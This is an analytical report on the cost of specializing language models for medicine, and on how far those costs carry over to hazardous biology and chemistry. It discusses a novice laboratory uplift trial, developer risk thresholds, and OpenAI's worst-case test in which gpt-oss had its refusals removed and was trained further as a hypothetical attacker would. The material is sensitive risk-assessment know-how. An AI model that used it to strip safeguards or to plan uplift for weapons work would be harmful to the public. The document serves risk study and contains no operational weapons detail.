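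The Portuguese and German studies' findings on large models don't conflict, because they measure different things. The German study divides a model's gain by the compute it used, while the Portuguese one compares two kinds of text for a model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter legal model needed fewer tokens than the smallest one (12.6 billion, compared with 33.6 billion), but each token took over nine times as much compute, so its training took about 3.5 times as much compute in total. A larger model can make better use of specialist text and still need more compute to specialize.

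### Adding specialist text earlier

All these projects added domain text to a finished model. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead mix specialist text into the original pretraining, usually as 1 to 5% of the tokens, and then fine-tune on the same text. In trials with a 1-billion-parameter model and specialist collections of 300 million tokens, this reduced the final prediction error, compared with fine-tuning alone, by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These gains are small, but matching them by ordinary pretraining took 1.4 to 1.75 times as many tokens. The surrounding general text seems to stop the model from memorizing the collection, even when it repeats dozens of times.

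The benefit of mixing in task examples early depends on how much related text the model sees anyway. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, cutting Japanese from 10% of the ordinary pretraining text to 0.1% raised the benefit of adding translated examples early from about 2% to about 5%.

A toy experiment at Apple shows the same dependence for knowledge alone. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) had tiny models memorize two phone books of random names and numbers, which have no style to imitate. A model first trained on both books, then was split into two copies that each trained on one book. Splitting never helped when the books were identical. When they shared half their entries or none, and training time was limited, recall was best if the joint stage took only 20 to 40% of the compute. However, the models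 had just 13 million parameters, and a modern base model would have more room for new facts.

Developers who adapt an existing base model can't change its pretraining, so mixing in domain text early is mostly an option for those who can pay to train a model from scratch. The option of early mixing gives some support to Baichuan's decision to train from scratch, though the benefit would have to be large to justify a cost in the millions.

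### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement goes away once we account for the text the base model had already been trained on. The table lists the German exam gains alongside those from English medical projects. Two of the rows come from *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Christophe, Raha and colleagues, 2024). The team trained two Mistral models for four passes over 50 billion tokens of clinical text and 15 billion of general text. The base models gained almost nothing from this until the team also fine-tuned them on questions and answers, so the table compares fine-tuned models with and without the extra pretraining.

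| Study | Language | Base model | Tokens processed | Exam gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll and colleagues | German | Qwen2.5 7B | 22 billion | 6.2 |
| Doll and colleagues | German | Mistral Small 24B | 19 billion | 3.0 |
| Christophe and colleagues | English | Mistral 7B | 260 billion | 3.0 |
| Christophe and colleagues | English | Mixtral 8x7B | 260 billion | 2.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | English | Llama 2 70B | 129 billion | 2.5 |
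| Jeong and colleagues | English | Several, 7B to 70B | Varied | 1.6 |

The exams differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But the 7-billion-parameter model in the German study gained about twice as much as its English counterpart from less than a tenth of the tokens. English medical papers and web pages are common in general training data and German ones are much scarcer, so the larger gain came where the base model had probably been trained on less medical text in the study's language. The gain was also smaller in the 24-billion-parameter model, which already had more medical knowledge.

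Subtracting the gain from the control with random German text leaves 2 or 3 points for the medical content, about the same as in English. Public medical text may therefore add a few exam points to a model of this kind in either language, with the rest of the German gain coming from fluency. This comparison is rough because the tests differ and German medical vocabulary is part of both the language and the field.

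Newer base models appear to gain less from further training. The judge preferred the trained Qwen3 models by smaller margins than it did the trained Qwen2.5 models, and the scores for individual qualities such as clarity and factuality changed less. That fits the view that developers keep training base models on more of the public text in each field.

Losses on other tasks can also easily cancel out a gain of a few points on exams, as Dada and colleagues' results on clinical tasks suggest. Merging might have prevented part of the decline they found, but the HealthBench results show that merging doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

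Present evidence suggests that continued pretraining teaches both knowledge and style. Models learn the style sooner, and it raises their scores from automated judges more than the knowledge does. The knowledge adds a few points if the base model was already trained on most of the field's text. Nobody has measured well how much a strong base model gains when it was trained on almost none of that text. Tests on German medicine are a weak substitute, because the models had already learned medicine in English and could apply much of it in German.

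### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would start with a large, modern base model that has a known gap in its knowledge. Qwen's developers haven't disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't tell what text those models had already been trained on. The cleanest method would be to remove a harmless subject, such as veterinary medicine, from the original training text. Pretraining a model like the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 this way would cost about $4 million at current prices. A cheaper method would be to use laws or treatment guidelines published after the model's developer finished collecting text. The model's training text would still cover the surrounding subject, though, so the gap would be narrower.

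Researchers would then train one copy of the model on text about the missing subject and another on the same amount of professional writing about something else, to measure how much of any improvement came from style. Qualified people would grade open-ended answers from both copies and the base model without knowing which model wrote each answer, and would score correctness separately from presentation. If only the first copy became more correct, it had learned the subject from the text, whereas equal gains in both would mean that the copies had mostly learned a manner of writing. Grading at several checkpoints would also show whether the German learning curves hold for a larger model and a wider gap.

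Once the base model exists, expert grading would cost more than training. Training on five billion tokens would cost about $2,000 in compute for each 32-billion-parameter copy. If the three models each answered 200 questions and two experts each spent ten minutes on every answer, one round of grading would take 200 hours. At $135 an hour, that would cost $27,000, nearly seven times as much as training both copies.

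## Whether machine-written data can replace paid experts

A developer could avoid most of the cost of experts if a strong model could write the training examples and grade the answers. Examples written by a model are called synthetic data. A teacher model writes them, and a student model trains on them.

Medical projects suggest that models can already write most of the training data very cheaply. Models are less able to supply knowledge the teacher model lacks, or to judge open-ended work without help from doctors.

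### MeditronFO

EPFL's successor to Meditron is a well-documented example. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) describes a set of 533,888 training examples, which the team released with its code and models so that others could audit the whole process. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote every answer and nearly two thirds of the questions. The remaining questions came from public collections, mostly medical exams. The model wrote some questions by imitating the style of five existing ones, and others by reading a clinical guideline and writing about ten multiple-choice questions based on it. It also wrote 24,000 short patient cases, modelled on cases that clinicians had designed to trick models into making mistakes.

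Four clinicians helped write the prompts for the new questions. They reviewed drafts and sample questions and found problems that a non-specialist could easily have missed. One draft told the teacher model to avoid outdated treatments, which might have ruled out reasonable care in places with few resources. Their work shaped about 338,000 questions, at a far lower cost than paying experts for each task.

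To check the multiple-choice answers, the team gave the teacher up to eight attempts at each question and kept an answer only if it matched the one on record. About 8% of these questions never produced a match, and the team dropped them. This check is weaker than it sounds. Someone guessing among four options would match the recorded answer at least once in eight attempts with a probability of:

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90

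The teacher does much better than guessing, so most matches probably reflect real knowledge, but a match doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound. The team's counts imply that only about a third of the final examples matched an answer from a person. Another 56% matched an answer the teacher itself had given when it wrote the question, and the remaining 11% were open-ended and had no recorded answer.

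The team also removed test questions from the training set. A program flagged any example that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question, compared the two more closely, and discarded near matches. It removed 4,197 of about 600,000 examples, all but 84 of them from the public collections.

One clinician then checked 60 examples from an early version of the set and rejected ten, six for factual errors and four for unsafe advice. The team changed its process to prevent these faults. When two other models checked the same examples, each caught only three of the six factual errors. The same two models flagged 10% and 12% of a sample from the final set, but the real error rate could be higher, since they had missed errors in the earlier version.

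### What seven GPU-hours bought

One version of MeditronFO started from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, a Swiss model with public training data. Training took 51 minutes on eight chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20 at the H100 rate. The six main models together took 804 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,400. These figures leave out the compute the teacher model used to write the questions and answers.

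The table shows scores before and after training for four of the models. The exam column gives the average score on four medical exams. The last column gives the score on a test of following exact instructions, such as a required format or length.

| Base model | Exams | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length | Exact instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 46.5 → 49.8 | 26.0 → 42.1 | 27.0 → 33.2 | 70.1 → 38.6 |
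| Apertus 70B | 50.6 → 55.9 | 39.4 → 49.3 | 35.7 → 40.3 | 63.4 → 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 52.1 → 57.0 | 26.6 → 41.6 | 28.3 → 37.4 | 69.3 → 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7 → 59.3 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 47.3 → 45.9 | 74.7 → 54.7 |

The small Apertus model gained 3.3 points on the exams and 16 on HealthBench. But its answers became three times as long, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric. Adjusted for length, the HealthBench gain was about 6 points. That is still a lot for $20 of training, though the model became much worse at following exact instructions. Part of that loss came from the teacher's style. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a different teacher answer the same questions, the instruction score fell only to 49.5%, rather than to 38.6%.

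Gemma 3, the strongest base model, gained almost nothing. Google's MedGemma started from Gemma 3 and scored 7.3 points higher than it on these exams. Google also trained largely on a larger model's answers, so synthetic data can evidently improve a strong base model more than it did here.

The public exam questions mattered more than the new machine-written ones. Removing the public questions cut the exam average by 2.2 points for the smaller Apertus and 3.4 for the larger, while removing any one of the machine-written sets changed it by about a point at most. This is partly because the public questions came from the same exams as the tests. Still, people wrote most of the questions that raised the exam scores, and MeditronFO's costs don't include their labour.

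### Clinicians' part in the grading

Models did the final grading, but they relied on earlier work by clinicians. Using HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the grading model agreed with individual physicians on whether an answer met a criterion about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The choice of grader still matters, since two models scored the same answers at 59.9% and 69.3%.

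For a second test, the team used MOOVE, a platform where clinicians write difficult cases and compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Three models voted on the better answer in the clinicians' place. On 576 pairs of answers where all the reviewing clinicians had agreed, the models' verdict matched theirs 75% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger general model, agreed with the clinicians less often than any of the smaller open models the team tried, so a developer can't assume that the most capable model will be the best judge.

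The three models used as judges preferred the trained Apertus 8B to its base model in 74% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that clinicians would prefer MeditronFO's answers, because only three of the 1,325 pairs they reviewed included one. If the new models make mistakes that the judges overlook, the clinicians' review would not have found them.

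Those 1,325 pairs took 3,482 reviews by 200 unpaid clinicians, which is partly why MeditronFO was cheap. If each review took ten minutes, paying the clinicians $135 an hour would have cost about $78,000, over 30 times the cost of training all six models.

### Selecting a small set of examples

Experts would also cost less if a model needed far fewer examples. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data*, report that models trained on a well-chosen 1% of a medical dataset matched models trained on all of it. Their method favours examples that score high on both difficulty and influence. Difficulty is how much medical knowledge and reasoning the question requires, and influence is an estimate of how strongly training on the example would change the model.

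The supplement to *Towards Efficient Medical Reasoning with Minimal Fine-Tuning Data* describes a pilot experiment on 17,000 examples from FineMed, a machine-written dataset introduced in *FineMedLM-o1* (2025). The researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 170 examples each. Copies trained on hard, influential examples averaged 56.1% over nine tests, compared with 49.0% for those trained on examples that were neither hard nor influential. Models did nearly all the rating, and three clinicians advised on what good clinical reasoning should include.

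If 170 examples are enough, paying experts to write them becomes realistic again. At $200 to $2,000 per example, the total would be $34,000 to $340,000. But Zhuang and colleagues chose their examples from a large existing pool, and an expert writing new ones can't be sure which will be influential. Training on 1% of the dataset could also have matched training on all of it because the whole dataset taught the model very little. Qwen3 had probably learned a good deal of medicine before this training.

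Other results suggest that small sets have limits. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested a different selection method on medical questions. Training on the selected 30% of the data usually beat training on a random 30%, but training on the full dataset was better on some exams, perhaps because factual recall depends on broad coverage. *OctoMed* used over 8 million examples to get the best results among open models on a range of medical tests.

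### Reasoning from a knowledge graph

A teacher can also make fewer mistakes if it works from reliable facts. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used a medical knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms, drugs and other entities. GPT-4o picked out the medical terms in a question and its known answer. A program then found the shortest chains of links between those terms, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the most relevant chains. One chain ran from difficulty walking, through a loss of coordination called ataxia, to a type of brain tumour.

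GPT-4o then tried to answer each question using only the explanation. Of about 45,000 explanations, the team kept the 32,682 that led to the right answer. The whole job cost about $3,600 in fees, or 11 cents for each example kept, while a task from a human expert costs at least $200. The comparison slightly favors machine-written data, because people had already supplied the questions, the answers and the graph.

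Training on these examples raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 45.8% to 51.2%. Training the same model on an earlier dataset, for which GPT-4o had written explanations without a graph, raised it to 49.9%. The strongest starting model, which had already been trained on medical reasoning, gained only 1.4 points.

Doctors in seven specialties compared explanations from the two datasets without knowing their source. Each specialty covered more than 25 questions, and in every specialty the doctors preferred the explanations based on the graph. This is good evidence that the graph helped, but the doctors only chose the better of two explanations, and both may have had faults. The automatic check could also pass a poor explanation that simply stated the answer, because GPT-4o knew the answer when it wrote the explanation.

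### What the teacher can't supply

A model trained on the output of another model, called its teacher, rarely outperforms it. The teacher for the MeditronFO models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 59.9% on HealthBench, higher than any of them. Anyone who only wanted the most capable medical model could have downloaded gpt-oss-120b instead of training a new one. The EPFL team trained its own because it wanted models whose training data anyone could inspect. For other developers, synthetic data makes most sense when they need a smaller model or can't download the teacher.

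Checking answers doesn't remove this limit. MeditronFO's teacher failed all eight attempts on 8.4% of the questions with human answers, and on most of those it chose the same wrong option every time. Some of the recorded answers may be wrong. But where the teacher was mistaken, an expert's answer would have helped most, and the student never saw the correction because the team dropped the question.

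Reinforcement learning can train a model without a teacher. *Beyond Distillation* describes AlphaMed, a medical model that learned to reason by attempting public multiple-choice questions, with a reward for each correct answer and no explanations to copy. But this method requires questions with known answers, which most clinical work and research can't provide.

Synthetic data is therefore hardest to trust for open-ended work. A review, *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), warns that unverified reasoning can read fluently and still contain logical flaws. Developers can generate far more examples than they need and filter them. *ReasonMed* (2025) kept 370,000 examples from 1.7 million machine-written attempts after other models had checked and corrected them. That should catch careless errors, but models trained on similar text may share the same misconceptions. Someone qualified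 still has to check a sample, and such people can be hard to find. Doll and colleagues used a model to judge their German medical answers because they had no medical experts available.

Human reasoning also seems to add something that synthetic reasoning lacks. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) trained three models on reasoning taken from published case reports, in which doctors explain how they reached a diagnosis. All three improved, including the model that Wu and colleagues had already trained on their synthetic explanations. The doctors had written the reports for other reasons, so the researchers didn't have to pay them for the reasoning.

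The growth of the market for expert data also suggests that AI laboratories haven't found a full substitute for specialists. They have the best models and could generate almost unlimited synthetic data, yet they keep spending more on specialists. This is weaker evidence about downstream actors, because they usually have a stronger model to learn from, while a leading laboratory has to get new knowledge and judgement from people.

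### A test with equal budgets

None of these projects compared expert and synthetic data at the same cost. A direct test would give each approach $100,000 and the same base model. That would buy 74 expert tasks at $1,350 each, the earlier estimate for ten hours of expert work. It would buy about 900,000 synthetic examples at 11 cents each, though training would use some of the budget. The test could also include a third approach, paying experts to correct machine-written examples. They could correct about 4,400 at ten minutes each, and this may well be the best use of the money.

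Specialists who had no part in making the data would write 200 new open-ended questions and grade the answers blind, as in the proposed test of domain text. All answers would have the same length limit, because longer answers inflated MeditronFO's scores. The test should also include the base model and the teacher. With five models and the same grading time and pay as in the domain-text test, grading would cost about $45,000. Researchers should repeat the test with a stronger base model, because both MeditronFO and *MedReason* helped strong models least.

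Expert data should have its clearest advantage on questions the teacher gets wrong, so those questions would be the most informative. If it has no advantage there, a developer with a strong teacher would have little reason to pay for it.

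## Whether medical costs predict costs in hazardous domains

The prices so far come from fields where developers can work openly. A medical team can copy published papers, hire doctors through a job board and invite outsiders to look for mistakes. Hazardous domains are fields, such as parts of biology and chemistry, where expert-level help could contribute to mass harm. Someone with harmful aims in one of these fields would lose most of the medical team's advantages, but would also avoid some work that medical developers have to do. The medical figures could therefore be too low or too high for hazardous domains, and the error may differ between kinds of cost.

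### What the medical prices paid for

Most of the medical figures are the cost of raising a test score, which is at least two steps away from a real-world result. A model that does well on an exam may not help the person using it, and someone who gets useful help may still fail at the task. Meditron, for example, was tested on its accuracy on MedQA. The next step would be doctors making better decisions with the model, and the real-world result would be more patients recovering. Sixteen physicians also judged Meditron's answers, which comes closer to measuring help, but none of the medical projects priced here measured patients' recovery.

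*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, an essay from the University of Virginia (2026), applies the same distinction to biology. It argues that a computational benchmark matters less than what a person can do at the laboratory bench, where the work involves many small decisions that no one writes down. The cost of reaching a benchmark score therefore doesn't measure the cost of succeeding at the bench, let alone of producing a weapon.

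### Text and compute

Compute costs carry over from medicine to hazardous domains better than the other costs do. The formula doesn't depend on the subject of the text, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens would cost about $42,000 at the late-2026 rate in any field. Secrecy might make chip time more expensive, but even at triple the price, training would cost less than the lowest earlier estimate for 750 expert-written tasks.

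Domain text is harder to compare because some of the knowledge in a hazardous field has never been published, and governments restrict some of the rest. Training on the public text probably has much the same effect as training on medical literature. Base models have already trained on a lot of it, so training on it again may add only a few points.

The restricted part has no market price, so its cost can't sensibly be expressed as a multiple of the cost of medical text. Someone without access can't get it by spending more. How much this matters depends on how much of the useful knowledge is restricted. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that share, and a detailed one would be sensitive.

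### Experts and tests

The cost of expert labour could change much more. A medical developer can advertise for doctors at $180 an hour and hire as many as it can afford. A lawful developer in biology can get even better help. For example, OpenAI has worked with drug companies such as Amgen and Moderna on GPT-Rosalind. Testing the model on unpublished RNA sequences relied on a partnership with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics and on past scores from 57 human experts.

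A covert group can't recruit specialists this way. Most would refuse, some would report the approach, and a public advertisement would reveal the project. Higher pay may not help much, so the group might have to spend orders of magnitude more or do without them. A group that already includes a specialist pays no wages but is limited to that person's time. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. That doesn't establish that they meant harm, but it is a reason not to assume that only novices would try.

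The comparison with medicine is weakest for testing. Public science exams can measure a model's general knowledge of a hazardous field as cheaply as MedQA does in medicine, but there is no lawful way to find out whether the model's advice would work in practice. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's models, the company bases its judgement of biological and chemical risk mostly on tests run with people. Anthropic can bring in specialists openly for such tests, but a covert group would have trouble assembling a panel.

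Without good tests, a developer can easily mistake fluency for competence, as the results for the German medical models suggest. In a hazardous field, that mistake might go unnoticed until the work failed. Such mistakes add little to the cost of reaching a test score, but they could make up a large part of the cost of achieving a real-world outcome. The medical projects have no figure for this because they never tested outcomes either.

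### Skills that text doesn't capture

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by doing something and can't fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the muscle memory and sense memory of delicate laboratory work as examples, and says people learn them from hands-on mentors. A model trained on text has little chance to learn the parts of a skill that people couldn't write down.

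Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the problem goes beyond manual skill. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which others learn by working beside them for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organizations also have working habits that help or hinder learning. She draws on the history of state weapons programmes, where staff who received detailed protocols still needed on-site help from the people who wrote them.

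She disputes the claim, repeated since the 1980s about one technology after another, that new tools remove the need for expertise. She thinks AI advice has the same weakness as earlier written instructions, because a novice can't tell when it is wrong and even correct instructions need adapting to local conditions. She also argues that secrecy makes learning harder, since most covert programmes start with little expertise and organize themselves to avoid detection. The prospect of an inspection alone has led programmes to stop work and move equipment.

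Other analysts think AI is already weakening this barrier. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says language models can help replace tacit knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire, and that the most immediate risk is lower barriers for inexperienced people. The cost and expertise required for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century, argues a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as summarized in BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach*.

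Both sides could be partly right. A model can supply the kind of tip a colleague would give, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge takes this form. Whether a model can supply dexterity or a team's shared experience is much less clear. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that automated laboratories could reduce the competence needed, which would weaken her argument even if language models didn't improve. It also says that practitioners see the threat as less imminent than public debate suggests, but most of them don't write publicly, so outsiders can't easily check their reasons.

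Tacit knowledge limits what training can achieve, because another 100 billion tokens of text would leave out the same skills. It doesn't make a model more expensive to train. Experiments with people are needed to show whether this limit reduces the value of a good model slightly or almost entirely.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public experiment so far is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before they knew which group they would join.

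The participants then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for a more complex piece of biological work. The team gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

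The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) were switched off, so the trial tested how much the models could help people when these programs didn't interfere.

The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759).

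The secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference closest to significance was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence by itself, but the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

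After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. For completing the whole core sequence, they estimated a multiplier of 1.32, which would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 9%.

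### What the trial can and can't rule out

Far fewer people finished than anyone had expected, which made the trial much less informative than planned.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence. Reliably detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would take about 350 people in each group, by a standard sample-size calculation. The result is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

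Specialists and skilled forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, probably in part because the models had done so well on biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write many of these tests in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made errors where exact technical details mattered. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

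More use of the models didn't predict more success on the one task where enough people succeeded to check. The models may have reached the limit of their usefulness, or participants may have used them poorly. For example, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Better-trained users might have got more from the same models.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work. The trial tested only novices, and trained scientists may benefit more because they can recognize bad advice.

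The study's most important limitation is the age of its models. Apart from two released near the end of the study, participants used models available in June 2025, and several generations have followed. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk from frontier models.

### Developers' judgements of newer models

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

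Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1. The company had made the same judgement in July about Claude Opus 5, a model for general use. It describes its position on the lower threshold as conservative, because it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached it. So the judgement is partly a decision to apply stronger safeguards in case the risk is real, and it doesn't measure how many novices would succeed.

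Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its judgement on the higher threshold too. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to that threshold, so the July and September judgements may use slightly different definitions.

The September system card also supports part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Testers found that the model gave over-optimistic plans but corrected them when challenged. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A model can therefore have a specialist's knowledge and still be an unreliable guide for a novice.

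Tests of the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, show that people can find a model useful and still fall far short of a successful outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two research exercises in which 27 of 32 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report submitted so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

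These judgements are consistent with the trial because they concern models about a year newer, and because the developer is deciding when to take precautions, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed physical tasks. Repeating the trial with current models might well produce a larger effect. Until someone does, the size of the change since mid-2025 is unknown.

A further limitation for downstream actors is that the models Anthropic assessed are closed. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic gives the public a version with strong biology safeguards and requires organizations to apply for the more permissive one. Its judgements suggest what open-weight models may be able to do later, but not what it would cost to bring one to that level now.

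### Why the hazardous case could be cheaper

The strongest reason to expect lower costs is that developers already teach their models biology and chemistry for drug discovery and other research, and much of that knowledge is also relevant to hazardous work. The small gains of medical models over recent base models suggest that medical developers benefit from this general science training too. Where it covers what someone needs, the cost of extra training could fall by orders of magnitude, in some cases to nothing. No published study measures how much of a hazardous project it covers, and the share probably differs between planning and laboratory work.

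Base models also improve at no cost to the person who modifies them. Over time, this could cut the cost of reaching a given score by orders of magnitude, as it did when Llama 3 overtook Meditron, though this may take longer in biology.

A model that helps novices may need less knowledge than one that matches specialists, but more reliability. It may need less training in advanced material, because a novice can benefit from knowledge that any graduate student has. But a novice needs a model that is nearly always right or that detects its own mistakes, whereas a specialist can work with one that is wrong fairly often. Reliability is expensive to teach without experts to find the errors. Specializing a model for a hazardous domain is therefore probably somewhat cheaper than for medicine when the model answers simple questions, but it could be more expensive when the model supports long practical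 work.

A covert developer with harmful aims would probably save little by having no regulators or patients to satisfy. They could skip the safety evidence that a medical product needs, but the published medical costs are mostly for research models and already exclude regulatory approval. They could also skip the work of making answers cautious and polite, but most of the expert labour goes into making answers correct, which they would still need to do.

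The medical figures are a reasonable guide to the compute needed for a given benchmark score, but they may overstate how much further training on public text improves that score. They are a much poorer guide to the cost of getting useful help from a model, because the factors that raise and lower that cost could each change the total by orders of magnitude, and nobody has measured how they combine. They give no estimate of the cost of achieving an outcome. OpenAI's worst-case study, in which the company tried to make an open-weight model as capable as possible in biology, provides some direct evidence, which is otherwise lacking.

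### The price of measuring help

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty about useful help by testing novices on harmless laboratory tasks. They could randomly give each novice either an open-weight base model or a version specialized for that kind of work, and both models would need to answer every question. If the novices with the specialized model completed more tasks, the researchers could compare the gain with the cost of the training.

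Such a trial would cost far more than training most of the medical models. Participants in the 2025 trial attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, more than ten times the compute for Meditron-70B at current prices. With 350 people in each group, enough to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%, participants' time would cost about $2 million, before staff, supplies and the laboratory. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer people, because a larger share would succeed, but its results would be less informative about difficult work.

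## What worst-case tests of open-weight models found

In a worst-case test, researchers act as someone misusing an open-weight model might, making it as capable as they can in a hazardous domain. OpenAI did this with its own gpt-oss in 2025. Another team kept a subject out of a model's original training text and then tried to teach the model that subject. These tests are better evidence about hazardous fields than the medical projects are, though they still rely on written questions rather than laboratory work.

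### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, which was later used to train MeditronFO, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training material in the relevant field and a seven-figure dollar compute budget. The attacker couldn't have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

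OpenAI assumed an attacker could afford a seven-figure budget, which means at least $1 million. That is about 24 times what the compute for Meditron-70B would cost today, and 9 times the figure for Me-LLaMA-70B. OpenAI hasn't said what the test itself cost in chips, data or staff time.

Wallace and colleagues also gave their hypothetical attacker advantages that would be hard to buy. The attacker had access to unpublished material and to the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

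They removed the model's refusals and trained it further, mainly with reinforcement learning. They then compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk policy. A model reaches that level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

| Compared with | Result for the modified gpt-oss in biology |
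|---|---|
| o3, on four internal tests | One point ahead on one test, behind on the other three |
| o3, on four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level on average |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on SecureBio's tests | 3 to 5 points ahead on average |
| Other open models, on the internal tests | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind at finding faults in laboratory protocols |

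Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, but wouldn't advance the frontier. They didn't give the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's advance over them.

### How much of the improvement was new capability

The modified model scored substantially higher on many biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to its no longer refusing and its ability to use a web browser, neither of which taught it more biology.

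On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused the questions, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline. That baseline was only about 20%, so exceeding it is weak evidence of expertise.

Finding faults in protocols is a better test of what the extra training taught, because the released model seldom refused such questions. Wallace and colleagues added training aimed at this weakness, but the model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, which marks the 80th percentile of experts. It also fell short on a new test built from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't available online, so searching the web or remembering published text would have helped less.

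Further training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model hadn't refused and browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In harder exercises on simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved anything without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that specialist knowledge wouldn't fix, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon.

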